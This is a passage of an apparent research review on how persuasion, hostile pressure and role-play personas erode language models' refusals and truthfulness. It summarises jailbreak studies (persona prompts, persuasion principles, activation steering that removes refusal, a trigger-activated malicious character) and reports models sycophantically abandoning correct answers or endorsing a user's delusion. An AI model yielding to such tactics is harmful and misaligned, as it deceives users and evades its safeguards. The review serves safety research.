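Unity is also not a clear case of sycophancy. In one test, according to Knowledge at Wharton, Claude Haiku 4.5 complied 6% of the time when a stranger asked the question and 66% when a close relative did. Being a relative, unlike having permission, does not give the asker a better right to the answer. The model may have complied because refusing a relative would be out of character in the story, or because the relationship made the question seem innocent.

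Meincke and Shapiro also told Dolan that a model is more likely to do something if the user says a survey of people recommended it, but that citing a survey of AIs has no effect. If this holds up, models are responding to something more specific than the presence of a reason. However, the pilot suggests that citing other AIs can have an effect. Its social-proof prompts described how often other language models had complied, and raising that figure from 8% to 92% increased compliance with the drug request from 1% to 17.5%.

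### Borderline requests and smaller models

Meincke and colleagues first requested every candidate substance without persuasion. They then drew one from each of six categories, excluding those that the models always refused or always helped with. This was sensible, because persuasion cannot raise compliance above 100%, and its effect is hard to measure if compliance stays at zero. As a result, however, the rates of 35% and 51% apply to borderline requests, not to forbidden requests in general. An odds ratio of 1.9 corresponds to a rise in compliance from 50% to 66%, but from 1% to only about 2%.

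Researchers tested 49 combinations of request and persuasion principle on GPT-4o, the larger version of the pilot's model. The model always complied without persuasion in 12 combinations, and never complied with or without persuasion in 10. In the remaining 27, persuasion raised compliance from 23% to 33%. Leaving out the other 22 made the reported effect larger, since the average rise across all 49 combinations could not have exceeded about 6 percentage points.

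However, a low baseline does not guarantee safety, because a model that refuses plain requests may still comply under persuasion. In the pilot, commitment raised GPT-4o mini's compliance with the drug request from 0.7% to 100%, and authority raised it from 4.7% to 95.2%. Only tests that apply this kind of pressure can establish whether a stronger model's refusals would hold.

All three models in the main study were the smaller, cheaper ones in their makers' ranges, and the results may not carry over to the larger ones, though size alone is a poor predictor of compliance. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues asked models to write messages persuading people of harmful things. Recent GPT and Claude models almost never complied on the most extreme topics, whereas Gemini 3 Pro, a larger model than the one Meincke and colleagues tested,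 complied with almost any request without a jailbreak. Using persuasion on Gemini could have added little to its compliance in that test, and the results don't show whether it would have made the GPT and Claude models comply more often.

### Models that notice the persuasion

Models sometimes named the tactic in the reasoning they wrote before replying. In the praise condition, one model wrote that the user was "trying to butter me up". This shows that the models can recognise some persuasion attempts without being told about them, which may help explain why praise had so little effect. Dolan's account of newer models rebelling against obvious tactics suggests the same.

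When a model refuses a request and comments on the flattery in it, the comment does not show that noticing the tactic caused the refusal. A model may be more likely to comment on flattery when it is already going to refuse, and Meincke and colleagues do not report compliance rates separately for conversations with and without such a comment. The absence of a comment is just as hard to interpret, because a cue can influence a reply without appearing in the written reasoning.

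Meincke and colleagues argue that, because persuasion still worked on reasoning models, the susceptibility comes from patterns learned during training rather than from explicit reasoning. They suggest that models learned from human text how people respond to experts and favours, and that human feedback then reinforced agreeable behaviour, as the previous section described. This is plausible, but the experiment does not test it. All three models had reasoning switched on, so the only available comparison was with the older GPT-4o mini, which differs in many other ways. Running the same models with reasoning switched off would be a better test.

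### Resisting bad persuasion and accepting good correction

Compliance experiments score a model highest when it never yields to persuasion. In practice, users are often right, so a model must sometimes revise its response. For example, someone who is refused an answer about how to get rid of a wasps' nest should be able to explain the question and get one.

Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, built a test called DuET-PD that measures how well a model resists arguments for wrong answers and accepts corrections. Some of its multiple-choice questions cover knowledge in fields such as law and health, and others cover safety, where one option is the safe answer. After the model answers a question, a simulated user spends three turns arguing for a wrong answer if the model was right, or for the right answer if it was wrong. After each turn, the researchers ask the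 model the original question again, but leave this check out of the conversation history.

The experiments covered GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and seven small open models. On average, misleading persuasion made the models abandon 79% of their correct answers on knowledge questions and 52% on safety questions. GPT-4o, which did best, abandoned 51% of its correct answers on knowledge, so its accuracy fell from 56% to 27%. On safety it abandoned only 12%, but it also accepted only 26% of valid corrections, compared with 85% on knowledge, so part of its resistance on safety was a general tendency to keep its answers. In five of the seven open models, misleading persuasion changed answers to safety questions more often than valid corrections did.

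These results add to the earlier finding that models rarely give in on well-established facts. Models usually gave in less on safety questions than on hard knowledge questions, as one would expect if they were more confident in their safety answers. The test does not measure refusal directly, because choosing a safe option from a list differs from declining to write something harmful.

The simulated user tried six kinds of appeal, from evidence to emotion, and also repeated the claimed answer with no argument. Most of the apparent persuasion came from the user's assertion that another answer was correct. Repetition alone made the two OpenAI models abandon 32% of their correct answers, averaged over both kinds of question. Evidence, the most effective appeal, raised this to 41%, while emotional appeals raised it only to 34% to 35%. The open models gave in to repetition alone 76% of the time.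 No appeal raised that rate, and emotional appeals lowered it to about 66%.

Repetition was less effective in a study of seven models described in Hedrih (2026), *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*. A user kept insisting on a false statement, such as that a square has five sides. The most resistant model went along with the claim in 0.08% of its replies and the least resistant in 12.3%, though some models switched unpredictably between accepting and rejecting it. Differences in models and scoring explain some of the gap with DuET-PD, and the difficulty of the questions probably does too. Almost nothing in a model's training would support the claim that a square has five sides, whereas a wrong answer to a hard legal question may look reasonable.

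Tan and colleagues tried to improve Llama 3.1 8B, the most easily swayed of the nine. They first instructed it to be cautious in a system prompt. They also trained it with *direct preference optimisation*, which adjusts a model using pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model. They used one training set to teach it only to resist bad arguments, and another to teach it to accept good ones as well.

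| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Safety: correct answers abandoned | Safety: wrong answers corrected | Knowledge: correct answers abandoned | Knowledge: wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94% | 72% | 97% | 99% |
| Told to be cautious | 81% | 87% | 95% | 99% |
| Trained only to resist | 1% | 1% | 7% | 14% |
| Trained to resist and accept | 14% | 70% | 74% | 89% |

The third version resisted almost all persuasion on safety questions because it had learned to ignore the user, so it would rarely withdraw a mistaken refusal. Training on both kinds of argument worked much better, but only for safety. On knowledge questions, the model still abandoned three-quarters of its correct answers. A likely reason is that telling good arguments from bad ones requires knowing the answer. Before any persuasion, this version answered 89% of the safety questions correctly but only 38% of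 the knowledge questions. The same method generated the appeals for training and testing, so the improvement may be smaller against other kinds of persuasion.

### Hostile tone and explicit instruction

*Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (An, Song and colleagues, 2026) examined harsher forms of pressure, again with questions that have a correct answer. The user could demand obedience, insult the model's competence, make future approval depend on the answer, or insist that the model treat the user's version of reality as true. Each of these four cues was either present or absent, so their effects could be separated. The system prompt told the model to put either accuracy or the user's satisfaction first, which made 2 × 2⁴, or 32, versions of each question. The researchers gave six models all 32 versions of about 30,000 questions in English and Chinese. They measured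 accuracy and *deference*, which is how often a model yielded to a wrong answer that the user had suggested.

They fitted a logistic regression for each outcome to estimate how much each cue adds to the log-odds. They coded an absent cue as −1 and a present one as +1, so introducing a cue with coefficient β changes the log-odds by 2β and multiplies the odds by exp(2β). For GPT-5, reality denial had a coefficient of −1.80 for accuracy and 2.34 for deference, so it cut the odds of a correct answer by a factor of about 36 and raised the odds of yielding to the wrong suggestion by a factor of about 109. In the three open Qwen3 models, reality denial cut the odds of a correct answer by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8.

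GPT-5's figures are harder to interpret than they look, and may be less alarming. A 109-fold rise in the odds takes a model that yields 10% of the time to 92%, but it takes one that yields once in a thousand times to only about 10%. We cannot tell from the coefficients which case is closer to GPT-5's. By this measure, though, GPT-5 was far more sensitive than the small open models, so a more capable model is not necessarily harder to manipulate.

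The other cues had no consistent effect. A demand for obedience raised accuracy in Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max and lowered it in the other four models. An and colleagues suggest that a firm tone may make some models follow the multiple-choice format more carefully. Insults significantly increased deference only in GPT-5. Making approval depend on the answer, which resembles the pressure to please, increased deference in GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max but reduced it in Gemini. By contrast, a system prompt that put the user's satisfaction first lowered accuracy in all six models and significantly increased deference in all but Qwen3-Max.

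The effect of reality denial also depended on the system prompt. The published coefficients imply that reality denial multiplied Gemini's odds of deferring by about 3.6 under the system prompt that put accuracy first, and by about 0.4 under the one that put satisfaction first. Because these effects were opposite, Gemini seemed unaffected on average. Qwen3-Max followed the same pattern. Reality denial increased deference in all six models when the system prompt asked for accuracy, so an operator's instruction to be truthful does not remove the weakness.

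Reality denial depends less on tone than the other three cues do. The user tells the model to disregard facts that contradict them and to answer as though their description were correct. Compliance may be sycophancy, or the model may be following an instruction to reason from a false premise, as it properly would for a puzzle or a piece of fiction. An and colleagues did not include a version in which the user politely asked the model to suppose that something false was true. If that version had reduced accuracy as much, the explanation would be the model's readiness to accept a premise, which users also rely on when they assign it a character.

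## How an assigned persona changes a model's behaviour

Suppose a customer tells the shop's assistant to play a generous shopkeeper, then asks for the staff discount code. The Assistant may treat the shopkeeper as a role and drop it when asked for the code. Or the model may stop writing as the Assistant and write as the shopkeeper instead. The second possibility is more worrying if refusal is a trait of the Assistant, because nothing in the shopkeeper's character would prevent him from giving out the code.

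Both possibilities assume that a model plays characters. Shanahan and colleagues argued in 2023 that role-play and simulation are useful ways to think about language models, and Marks and colleagues list them among the earlier writers behind the persona selection account. One piece of evidence for that account comes from an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code in answer to simple programming requests, and it also began to express a desire to harm humans. Marks and colleagues explain that training makes the Assistant more like whoever would have written the examples, and someone who secretly adds security flaws is probably malicious. The wider effect disappeared when the training prompts openly asked for insecure code, since a helpful programmer might well supply it on request.

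Other results fit the account less easily. Automated searches can find strings of near-gibberish that make a model comply with harmful requests, and it is hard to see why gibberish would make a character more compliant. Marks and colleagues suggest that such strings impair the model's ability to portray the Assistant, rather than changing the character itself. That may be right, but an account that can explain contrary results as failures of portrayal is hard to refute from behaviour alone. Researchers have therefore looked for the characters in the model's activations.

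### A map of characters

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped the characters that three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) can adopt. They listed 275 roles, from reviewer and lawyer to ghost and leviathan. They wrote five system prompts for each role and paired each prompt with the same 240 questions, producing 1,200 replies per role. They chose questions that different characters would answer differently, such as what the speaker thinks of people who take credit for others' work. A judge model discarded replies that ignored the role and separated those fully in character from those in which the model still identified itself as an AI.

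A model processes text in a series of layers, each of which computes several thousand activations for every token. Lu and colleagues took the activations from a middle layer and averaged them over all the tokens in a role's replies to get what they call a role vector. Averaging removes most of what was specific to any one question, leaving what the replies had in common. Some roles produced two vectors, one for full and one for partial role-play, so each model had between 377 and 463 role vectors.

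The researchers then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. Between 4 and 19 of these directions, called components, accounted for 70% of the variation among roles, depending on the model. The first component had roles such as bard, ghost and trickster at one end, and evaluator, reviewer and consultant at the other.

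To locate the Assistant among these roles, Lu and colleagues asked the same questions with no role assigned. They scaled each component from 0 to 1, with the two most extreme roles at the ends. The default Assistant was 0.03 from one end of the first component and well inside the range on each of the next nine. Inside these models, characters therefore seem to differ mainly in how much they resemble the Assistant.

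Although the three models come from different companies, they arrange the roles along this component in almost the same way, with a correlation above 0.92 between any two models. Agreement is weaker on the later components, which are also harder to interpret.

Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis more simply, as a difference between two averages:

**a** = **m** − (**r**₁ + **r**₂ + … + **r**ₙ)/n

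Here **m** is the average activation of the default Assistant, and **r**₁ to **r**ₙ are the vectors for fully played roles. A reply's position on the axis is the dot product of its average activation and **a**, divided by the length of **a**. A high value means the reply resembles the Assistant's usual ones. The axis points in much the same direction as the first principal component, but the researchers recommend the difference of averages for other models, where the first principal component might represent something else.

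The directions that distinguish roles account for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations on ordinary chat replies. The rest probably reflects the replies' subject and grammar. Lu and colleagues doubt that a single direction can capture everything about the Assistant.

### Where the axis comes from and what it controls

The axis appears to exist before post-training. Lu and colleagues fed replies from the chat version of Gemma 2 27B to the pretrained version, repeated the analysis, and found nearly identical components. They also steered two pretrained models towards the Assistant end of the axis and let them complete openings such as "My job is to". The completions mentioned supportive professions, such as therapist and consultant, more often and religious or spiritual callings less often. As the persona selection account predicts, post-training apparently built the Assistant from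 helpful human characters that the models could already write, and added details such as being an AI.

Steering the chat models along the axis showed that it affects their behaviour as well as describing it. Lu and colleagues chose 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, which the models normally adopt while still saying that they are AI systems. When steered away from the Assistant, the models took on these roles more completely. Qwen, in the role of an economist, said it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write in a mystical, theatrical style, whatever their assigned role.

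The researchers also steered the models while giving them persona-based jailbreaks from Shah and colleagues' collection. Steering towards the Assistant made harmful replies much rarer, and steering away made them slightly more common. But refusals increased only a little, and only in some of the models. More often, the model still answered, but harmlessly, for instance by suggesting a legal boycott where it had previously suggested sabotage. The axis therefore affects what sort of answer the character gives, rather than simply switching refusal on or off.

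### How much of the Assistant remains in a role

A reply can be far from the Assistant's usual replies and still share many of the Assistant's traits. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) examined this with sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's activations down into thousands of separate *features*, many of which correspond to a recognisable idea or habit. They gave Gemma-3-4B, a small chat model, emotional messages from users. In one condition the model answered as itself, in another it answered in one of four assigned roles (a janitor in a CD shop, an English teacher, a factory robot or a dog), and in a third it wrote stories in which characters expressed the same emotions.

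Many of the features associated with the Assistant stayed active when the model played an assigned role. A feature that makes the model validate the user's feelings was active in at least 99.5% of replies, whether the model spoke as the Assistant, a teacher or a dog. Another, which introduces the idea of being an AI, was active in 47% to 99% of replies, depending on the role. Most such features were almost never active when the model wrote a story, so playing a shopkeeper involves different internal activity from writing a story about one.

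The roles mainly added their own vocabulary and manner, along with a state that Danilov and colleagues call Immersive Simulation Mode. The clearest signs of this state were two features in an early layer. When the researchers suppressed them, the model stopped speaking as the character and began to sound like an assistant trying to portray it, often with an introduction in the Assistant's usual style.

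These findings favour the view that the Assistant plays a persona as an actor plays a part. They do not show that the Assistant would prevent a harmful answer while in a role, because the study used harmless roles and did not measure refusal. The persistence of emotional validation could also be a weakness. If a role keeps the Assistant's tendency to comfort the user but loses some of its caution, a role-play prompt could exploit sycophancy too.

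### Drift without an assigned role

A model can move away from the Assistant even when nobody has asked it to adopt another persona. Lu and colleagues had three other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns with each model under study. They ran 100 conversations for each of four subjects: coding, writing, personal problems people take to a therapist, and philosophical questions about AI. The models stayed close to the Assistant when coding and writing but moved steadily away from it in the therapy-like and philosophical conversations, a change Lu and colleagues call *persona drift*.

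Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position on the axis depends mostly on the latest user message and much less on where the model was before, although the word "drift" suggests a gradual movement over many turns. They converted about 15,000 user messages into numerical summaries of their meaning and used these to predict where the model's next reply would fall on the axis. The messages explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Requests for checklists, edits or technical explanations kept the model near the Assistant, while messages that disclosed distress, asked for a particular author's voice or pressed the model to describe its own experience drew it away.

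The first figure, 53% to 77%, probably overstates the influence of any single message. The analysis pooled all four subjects, and a message about a software bug also shows that the whole conversation is about coding. Part of the figure may therefore reflect the difference between coding and therapeutic conversations. Repeating the analysis within each subject would show how much the latest message matters by itself.

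There is some independent evidence that a model's persona responds quickly to the latest message. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen a role that involved dealing in inside information, which moved it far from the Assistant persona. Several ordinary requests for explanations then brought it back into the normal range, although nobody had cancelled the role. It refused the next unethical request about half the time, whereas it had consistently complied before.

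Emotional messages can also have an immediate effect. Danilov and colleagues found one of their immersion features active in 4% of the default Assistant's replies overall, but in 23% when the user expressed stress and 16% when the user expressed anger. The Assistant sometimes answered such messages with theatrical language and stage directions. Gemma entered this state at once, while Llama-3.1-8B moved into it over several turns, so the speed of drift may depend on the model.

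Coding may not keep a model in character as the usual Assistant as reliably as Lu and colleagues' results suggest. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models parts of a real coding session of 1,242 user turns, presented as the models' own history, and then asked unrelated questions such as which programming language they liked best. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler of the same length. A model might say it had no preferences after the filler, but name Python and explain why after the coding session. On a scale from 0 to 3 for how much a reply sounded like the usual Assistant, 17 of the 23 models scored at least 0.30 lower after the session.

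Lu and colleagues recorded activations in short conversations, while Ding and colleagues graded the wording of replies after very long ones. The drop in the longer sessions often appeared by the first point measured, and shuffled or unrelated sessions produced a similar drop. Almost any real content seems to have made the models less guarded about preferences than filler did. This changes the Assistant's manner, but a model that says it likes Python is not necessarily more likely to break a rule.

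### Distance from the Assistant and harmful replies

To test whether distance from the Assistant matters for safety, Lu and colleagues combined the 275 roles with ten innocuous questions to make 2,750 opening turns. They recorded where each opening reply fell on the axis, then continued the conversation with each of 440 harmful questions. The further the first reply was from the Assistant, the more often the second was harmful. The correlations were between 0.39 and 0.52, which, when squared, means that distance accounts for only about 15% to 27% of the variation.

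Much of the remaining variation depends on which character the model is playing. The angel and the demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave harmful answers more often. Replies very close to the Assistant were rarely followed by harmful ones. Lu and colleagues conclude that moving away from the Assistant makes harmful traits possible but not inevitable. The same evidence would also fit a simpler explanation, that the model answers as its character would and that most characters on the list have fewer scruples than the Assistant.

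Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) provide more evidence in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* that the type of character matters. They trained two small models on answers to everyday questions about health, careers and car maintenance, written in the voice of a malicious character. The models then behaved maliciously on other subjects, but their scores on a test of general knowledge hardly changed. In a second experiment, the malicious character appeared only when the prompt contained a trigger, and the model otherwise gave normal answers. This shows that a model can seem well behaved under standard questioning and still have a different character that certain prompts bring out. Prompts that matched the character's disposition also made the trained models easier to jailbreak. Because the researchers trained the malicious character into the models, the experiments do not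 show how often ordinary models contain one that is as easy to bring out.

### Refusal that a model computes but does not express

We can learn little about how refusal itself changes from a model's position on the Assistant Axis. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, studied refusal in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They first located a refusal direction by subtracting the models' average activations on harmless requests from those on harmful ones. They then located a direction for what they call a compliant persona by taking the difference between activations under two sets of system prompts, one telling the model to give full and direct answers and the other telling it to be evasive or withhold information.

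Adding the compliant direction at layer 20 cut Llama's refusal rate on 313 forbidden requests from 97.4% to 1.6%, and Qwen's from 69.0% to 31.9%. Two attempts to undo the effect followed, one deleting everything along the compliant direction and the other adding the refusal direction. The table gives the results for Llama, which has 32 layers.

| Changes to Llama-3.1-8B's activations | Refused | Judged harmful | Neither |
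|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Compliant direction added at layer 20 | 1.6% | 42.2% | 56.2% |
| Same, then compliant direction deleted at layer 20 | 96.8% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Same, then compliant direction deleted at layer 22 | 85.9% | 10.2% | 3.8% |
| Same, then compliant direction deleted at layer 24 | 49.8% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Same, then a random direction deleted at layer 22 | 1.6% | 44.4% | 54.0% |
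| Compliant direction added at layer 20, refusal direction at layer 14 | 2.6% | 95.8% | 1.6% |
| Compliant direction added at layer 20, refusal direction at layers 22 and 24 | 65.5% | 24.6% | 9.9% |

Zhong and Li follow earlier work that divides refusal into three stages: the model detects that a request is harmful, represents this as a signal along the refusal direction, and turns the signal into words. They argue that the compliant persona interferes with the last stage, so the model still computes that it should refuse but doesn't act on the result. Deleting the persona afterwards brought refusal back, which should not have happened if the persona had destroyed the signal. Strengthening the signal also helped, but only when it was done late.

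The headline recovery to 96.8% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers added the compliant direction and deleted it at the same layer, layer 20, which largely cancels the intervention. The result at layer 22 is more informative because the added direction had passed through further processing by then. Deleting it there still restored refusal to 85.9%, whereas deleting a random direction did nothing. Recovery was partial at layer 24, presumably because the persona had already affected the reply by other routes. Qwen recovered fully at layers 20 and 22, but hardly at all at layer 24.

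A larger problem is that the experiment's design partly guarantees its conclusion. An intervention at layer 20 cannot affect what the model computed in the first 19 layers, so it could only interfere with a late stage of processing. A real role-play prompt is present from the first layer, where it may change whether the model treats a request as harmful at all. The experiment shows that refusal can fail at a late stage, but not that it does so when a user assigns a persona.

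A direction that can induce a behaviour may not be needed to sustain it, as Jain and colleagues found for sycophancy. Zhong and Li tested deleting a direction only on compliance they had induced through that same direction. If a role-play prompt produces compliance by several routes, removing one of them may not restore refusal.

### What counted as compliance

The results also depend on how Zhong and Li graded the replies. They counted a reply as a refusal if a phrase such as "I can't" appeared in its first 500 characters. They counted any other reply as a successful bypass if either of two automated judges rated it harmful. They called the remaining replies degenerate and described them as typically incoherent or off-topic.

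By this standard, the steered Llama complied with about 42% of the requests and produced degenerate output for about 56%. Counting every lost refusal as a successful jailbreak would have more than doubled the measured jailbreak rate. The steered model still answered all 50 harmless questions coherently, so the steering had not simply broken it. The degenerate category includes every reply that fits neither of the other two categories, so it may contain some sensible but harmless replies.

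The 42% figure is uncertain. One of the two judges scored replies from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.5 as harmful. The steered replies averaged 0.07 on this scale, so at most about 14% of them could have scored above 0.5. Most of the 42% therefore comes from the other judge, a classifier called Llama Guard.

The two judges' results differed even more in the test that added the refusal direction early. Llama Guard flagged 98% of those replies, but GPT-4o, which graded how much harmful information each one contained, gave them an average of 0.01 out of 3, so they hardly ever gave useful help. The test therefore gives little support to the idea that an early refusal signal reaches the persona and stops there, since adding the direction early may simply have damaged the text.

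The 65.5% figure also overstates how well late strengthening of refusal worked. Llama Guard flagged 53.7% of all replies in that test as harmful, but only 24.6% counted as bypasses, so at least 29% must have been flagged despite containing a refusal phrase. Deleting the persona at layer 20 or 22 produced no such mismatch. The layer 22 deletion, which the random control matches exactly, remains the study's best evidence for a late effect.

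### Complying without leaving the Assistant

Zhong and Li also compared the compliant direction with the Assistant Axis, which they extracted for their own two models. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

| Pair of directions | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant persona and refusal | −0.18 | −0.28 |
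| Compliant persona and Assistant Axis | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Refusal and Assistant Axis | −0.12 | −0.06 |

The middle row is the most interesting for the relation between sycophancy and role-play. Moving a model along one direction changes its position along another by the distance moved times the cosine of the angle between them. Pushing Llama ten units towards compliance therefore moves it only one unit along the Assistant Axis, towards the Assistant. Immediately after the push that nearly eliminated refusal, the model was about as Assistant-like as before.

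This suggests that a safeguard can fail in two ways. The model can remain the Assistant but become too ready to oblige, which resembles sycophancy, or it can take on a character who has no reason to refuse. A monitor that tracked only the Assistant Axis could miss the first kind of failure. The compliant persona fits that kind quite well, since the prompts behind it contained instructions to give thorough, unhedged answers and did not assign a character like the shopkeeper. It is not quite sycophancy, though, because none of the prompts included an instruction to agree with the user.

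However, the geometry alone cannot establish the distinction. Two random directions in Llama's 4,096-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine of about 0.016, positive or negative, so 0.10 is small but well above chance. More importantly, directions at nearly right angles can still affect the same behaviour, because later layers may combine them.

Steering a model towards a critical role can make it less sycophantic, as Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) found in *Playing Devil's Advocate*. They took existing vectors for roles such as Skeptic and Judge from Lu and colleagues' collection and compared them with a direction built specifically to control sycophancy. The cosine similarities were all below 0.17 in absolute value. The researchers then steered Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B as the models answered philosophical questions on which the user had stated an opinion, and measured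 how strongly each model favoured the user's answer. Three critical roles (Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate) achieved 68% of the purpose-built direction's reduction in this preference in Gemma, and 98% in Qwen.

Part of the effect in Qwen may have come from disturbing the model in any direction, since random directions also reduced its sycophancy. In Gemma, random directions did very little, but the roles still worked. Kelkar and colleagues warn that a low cosine does not show that two directions act through separate mechanisms, and this also applies to the figures of 0.10 and 0.13.

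Their results also show that a persona can make a model less deferential, but roles such as Peacekeeper and Collaborator did not consistently make the models more sycophantic. A role's effect did not always match its name. Steering towards a Scientist or a Contrarian reduced sycophancy in Gemma, but in Qwen the researchers had to steer away from these roles to get the same result.

In long conversations, sycophancy and persona drift can occur together. In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, a simulated user became convinced that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that family members were worried. Qwen hedged at first. As the user pressed the point, the model moved away from the Assistant persona and began to endorse the user's beliefs, telling the user that they were not losing touch with reality. The activations do not show whether the sycophancy caused the drift or the drift caused the sycophancy.

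Testing whether flattery and role-play affect a model differently would require real prompts. Researchers could use flattery in some conversations and role-play in others to get the same model to break the same rule, and record its position on the Assistant Axis each time. If the effects do differ, the model should stay near the Assistant under flattery and move away from it under role-play. None of these studies made that comparison.

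### Persona and refusal in other architectures

All the models so far are transformers, which relate each word to earlier ones through a mechanism called attention. Some newer designs do without attention and carry forward a running summary of the text. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) compared the two types using actual role-play prompts. Bosco and Srinivasan defined the persona direction as the change in activations when they wrapped a harmful request in role-play, and measured its cosine similarity with the refusal direction.

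In the three models without attention, the cosine was between −0.30 and −0.49, so the role-play moved the activations away from refusal. In two transformers, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, it was 0.65 and 0.74, so the same kind of prompt moved the activations towards refusal. Mistral still complied with most of the wrapped requests. This roughly fits Zhong and Li's proposal that a transformer represents the request as one to refuse, and the persona prevents the refusal later. In the models without attention, role-play may weaken the refusal signal itself.

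That interpretation depends on where in the model one measures the cosines. The positive values come from the residual stream, the running total to which every layer of a transformer adds its results. When Bosco and Srinivasan measured only what the attention mechanism had just added, the cosines for the same two transformers were close to zero, between −0.11 and 0.17. They also found that steering with the refusal direction from the residual stream worked poorly and often produced nonsense. Zhong and Li measured their cosines in the residual stream too, so their results might also differ elsewhere in the model.

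In Bosco and Srinivasan's tests, strengthening a single refusal direction controlled every kind of attack except role-play. With this change, most replies to role-play prompts opened with a disclaimer, but some then answered in character. Bosco and Srinivasan suggest that the persona, still in the prompt, pulls the model back into character as it writes.

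## How often persona attacks succeed

Published success rates for persona prompts range from less than 1% to almost 90%. Some models resist far better than others, but much of the spread comes from what researchers ask for, how many times they ask, and what they count as a success.

### The first measurements

The best-known figures come from Shah and colleagues, who tested 43 kinds of content that developers prohibit. For each kind, they used one question, five personas and three prompts per persona. They collected three replies to each prompt, for a total of 1,935 per model.

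| Model | Harmful replies without a persona | Harmful replies with a persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.23% | 42.5% |
| Vicuna-33B | 0.23% | 35.9% |
| Claude 2 | 1.40% | 61.0% |

Shah and colleagues express the GPT-4 result as a 185-fold increase, but that ratio depends on very few replies. They collected 860 replies without a persona, 20 per question, so the 0.23% harmful rate represents just two replies. One more harmful reply would have cut the ratio to about 120, and one fewer would have doubled it. The rise of 42 percentage points is much more stable, but it is probably an underestimate because the judge missed many harmful replies. If the judge made the same errors on GPT-4's replies as on the hand-labelled sample, the true harmful rate with a persona was closer to 60%.

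A low rate of harmful replies to the bare questions may reflect harmless answers rather than refusals, because some of the published questions are mild. The one for disinformation asks how someone might spread their perspective widely, and another asks about the roles of men and women in society. GPT-4 could answer both sensibly, and the judge would count the answers as harmless. Given the persona of a propagandist, it answers the disinformation question with propaganda. That is a real failure, but it differs from getting a model to reveal something it has just declined to reveal. The method worked best on xenophobia (96%), disinformation (83%) and sexism (81%), averaged over the three models. A model playing a bigoted character can produce this kind of content just by voicing the character's opinions.

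The team that mapped the Assistant Axis later tested Shah and colleagues' prompts on the three open models it studied, using 1,100 persona-question pairs. Depending on the model, 65.3% to 88.5% of replies were harmful, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the questions were asked without a persona. Some of the questions were plainly harmful, including one about ransomware, so mild wording cannot explain the whole effect. The results show that a method from 2023 still worked on open models that people were using in 2026. The rates were higher than in the 2023 study, but this does not show that models became less safe, because the team tested different models and used a different judge.

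*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) put harmful requests inside four role-play framings and found that refusals fell sharply in all four open models tested (7 to 14 billion parameters). *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* used automated search to find persona prompts that cut refusal rates by 50–70% across several models.

### Fewer refusals of hateful text

*PersonaHate* aimed to produce synthetic hate speech for training detectors, so it needed models that would write it. It compared direct requests for negative text about an identity group with requests to write as a particular character. Each condition had 3,400 prompts, which paired 100 personas with 34 groups. The table's last column comes from the paper's much larger data-generation run and gives the share of answers that at least four of six judges called hateful.

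| Model | Refused, direct request | Refused, with a persona | Hateful, among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96.2% | 29.5% | 3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 79.9% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 87.7% | 4.3% |

The persona may not have caused all of the sharp fall in GPT-4o-mini's refusals, because the prompts also presented the task as creative writing with an educational purpose. The researchers did not test that framing without a character.

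The two conditions may also have used different kinds of requests. The persona figures match, to the decimal, the refusal rates in the data-generation run, where half of the 155,380 prompts asked for the character's *positive* views of a group. If the figures come from that run, the comparison is between requests for hostile text and a mix of hostile and friendly requests, and a model has little reason to refuse the friendly ones.

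In the data-generation run, GPT-4o-mini answered 70.5% of the prompts, and 3.6% of its answers were hateful, so about 2.5% of the prompts produced hate speech. Even if all of it came from the prompts that asked for negative views, the rate for those prompts would be only about 5%. The same calculation for Claude 3 Haiku gives about 1%. The paper is inconsistent, though, and elsewhere reports hate rates for GPT-4o-mini of 21.3% with personas drawn from an extremist forum and 6.8% with general ones. By either set of figures, most of the model's in-character answers were not hateful.

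All three are small models from earlier generations, so the results say little about current ones.

### Ordinary personas and intended readers

Even a benign persona can reduce refusals. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) asked gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to divide points between members of two groups that differed in some trivial way, a task from a classic psychology experiment. In one version, the model refused 23.8% of the time with no persona, 2.5% when the system prompt described it as warm and cooperative, and 1.9% when the prompt described it as sceptical and independent-minded. Across all four versions, refusal rates ranged from 10.0% to 23.8% without a persona and from 0% to 4.4% with one.

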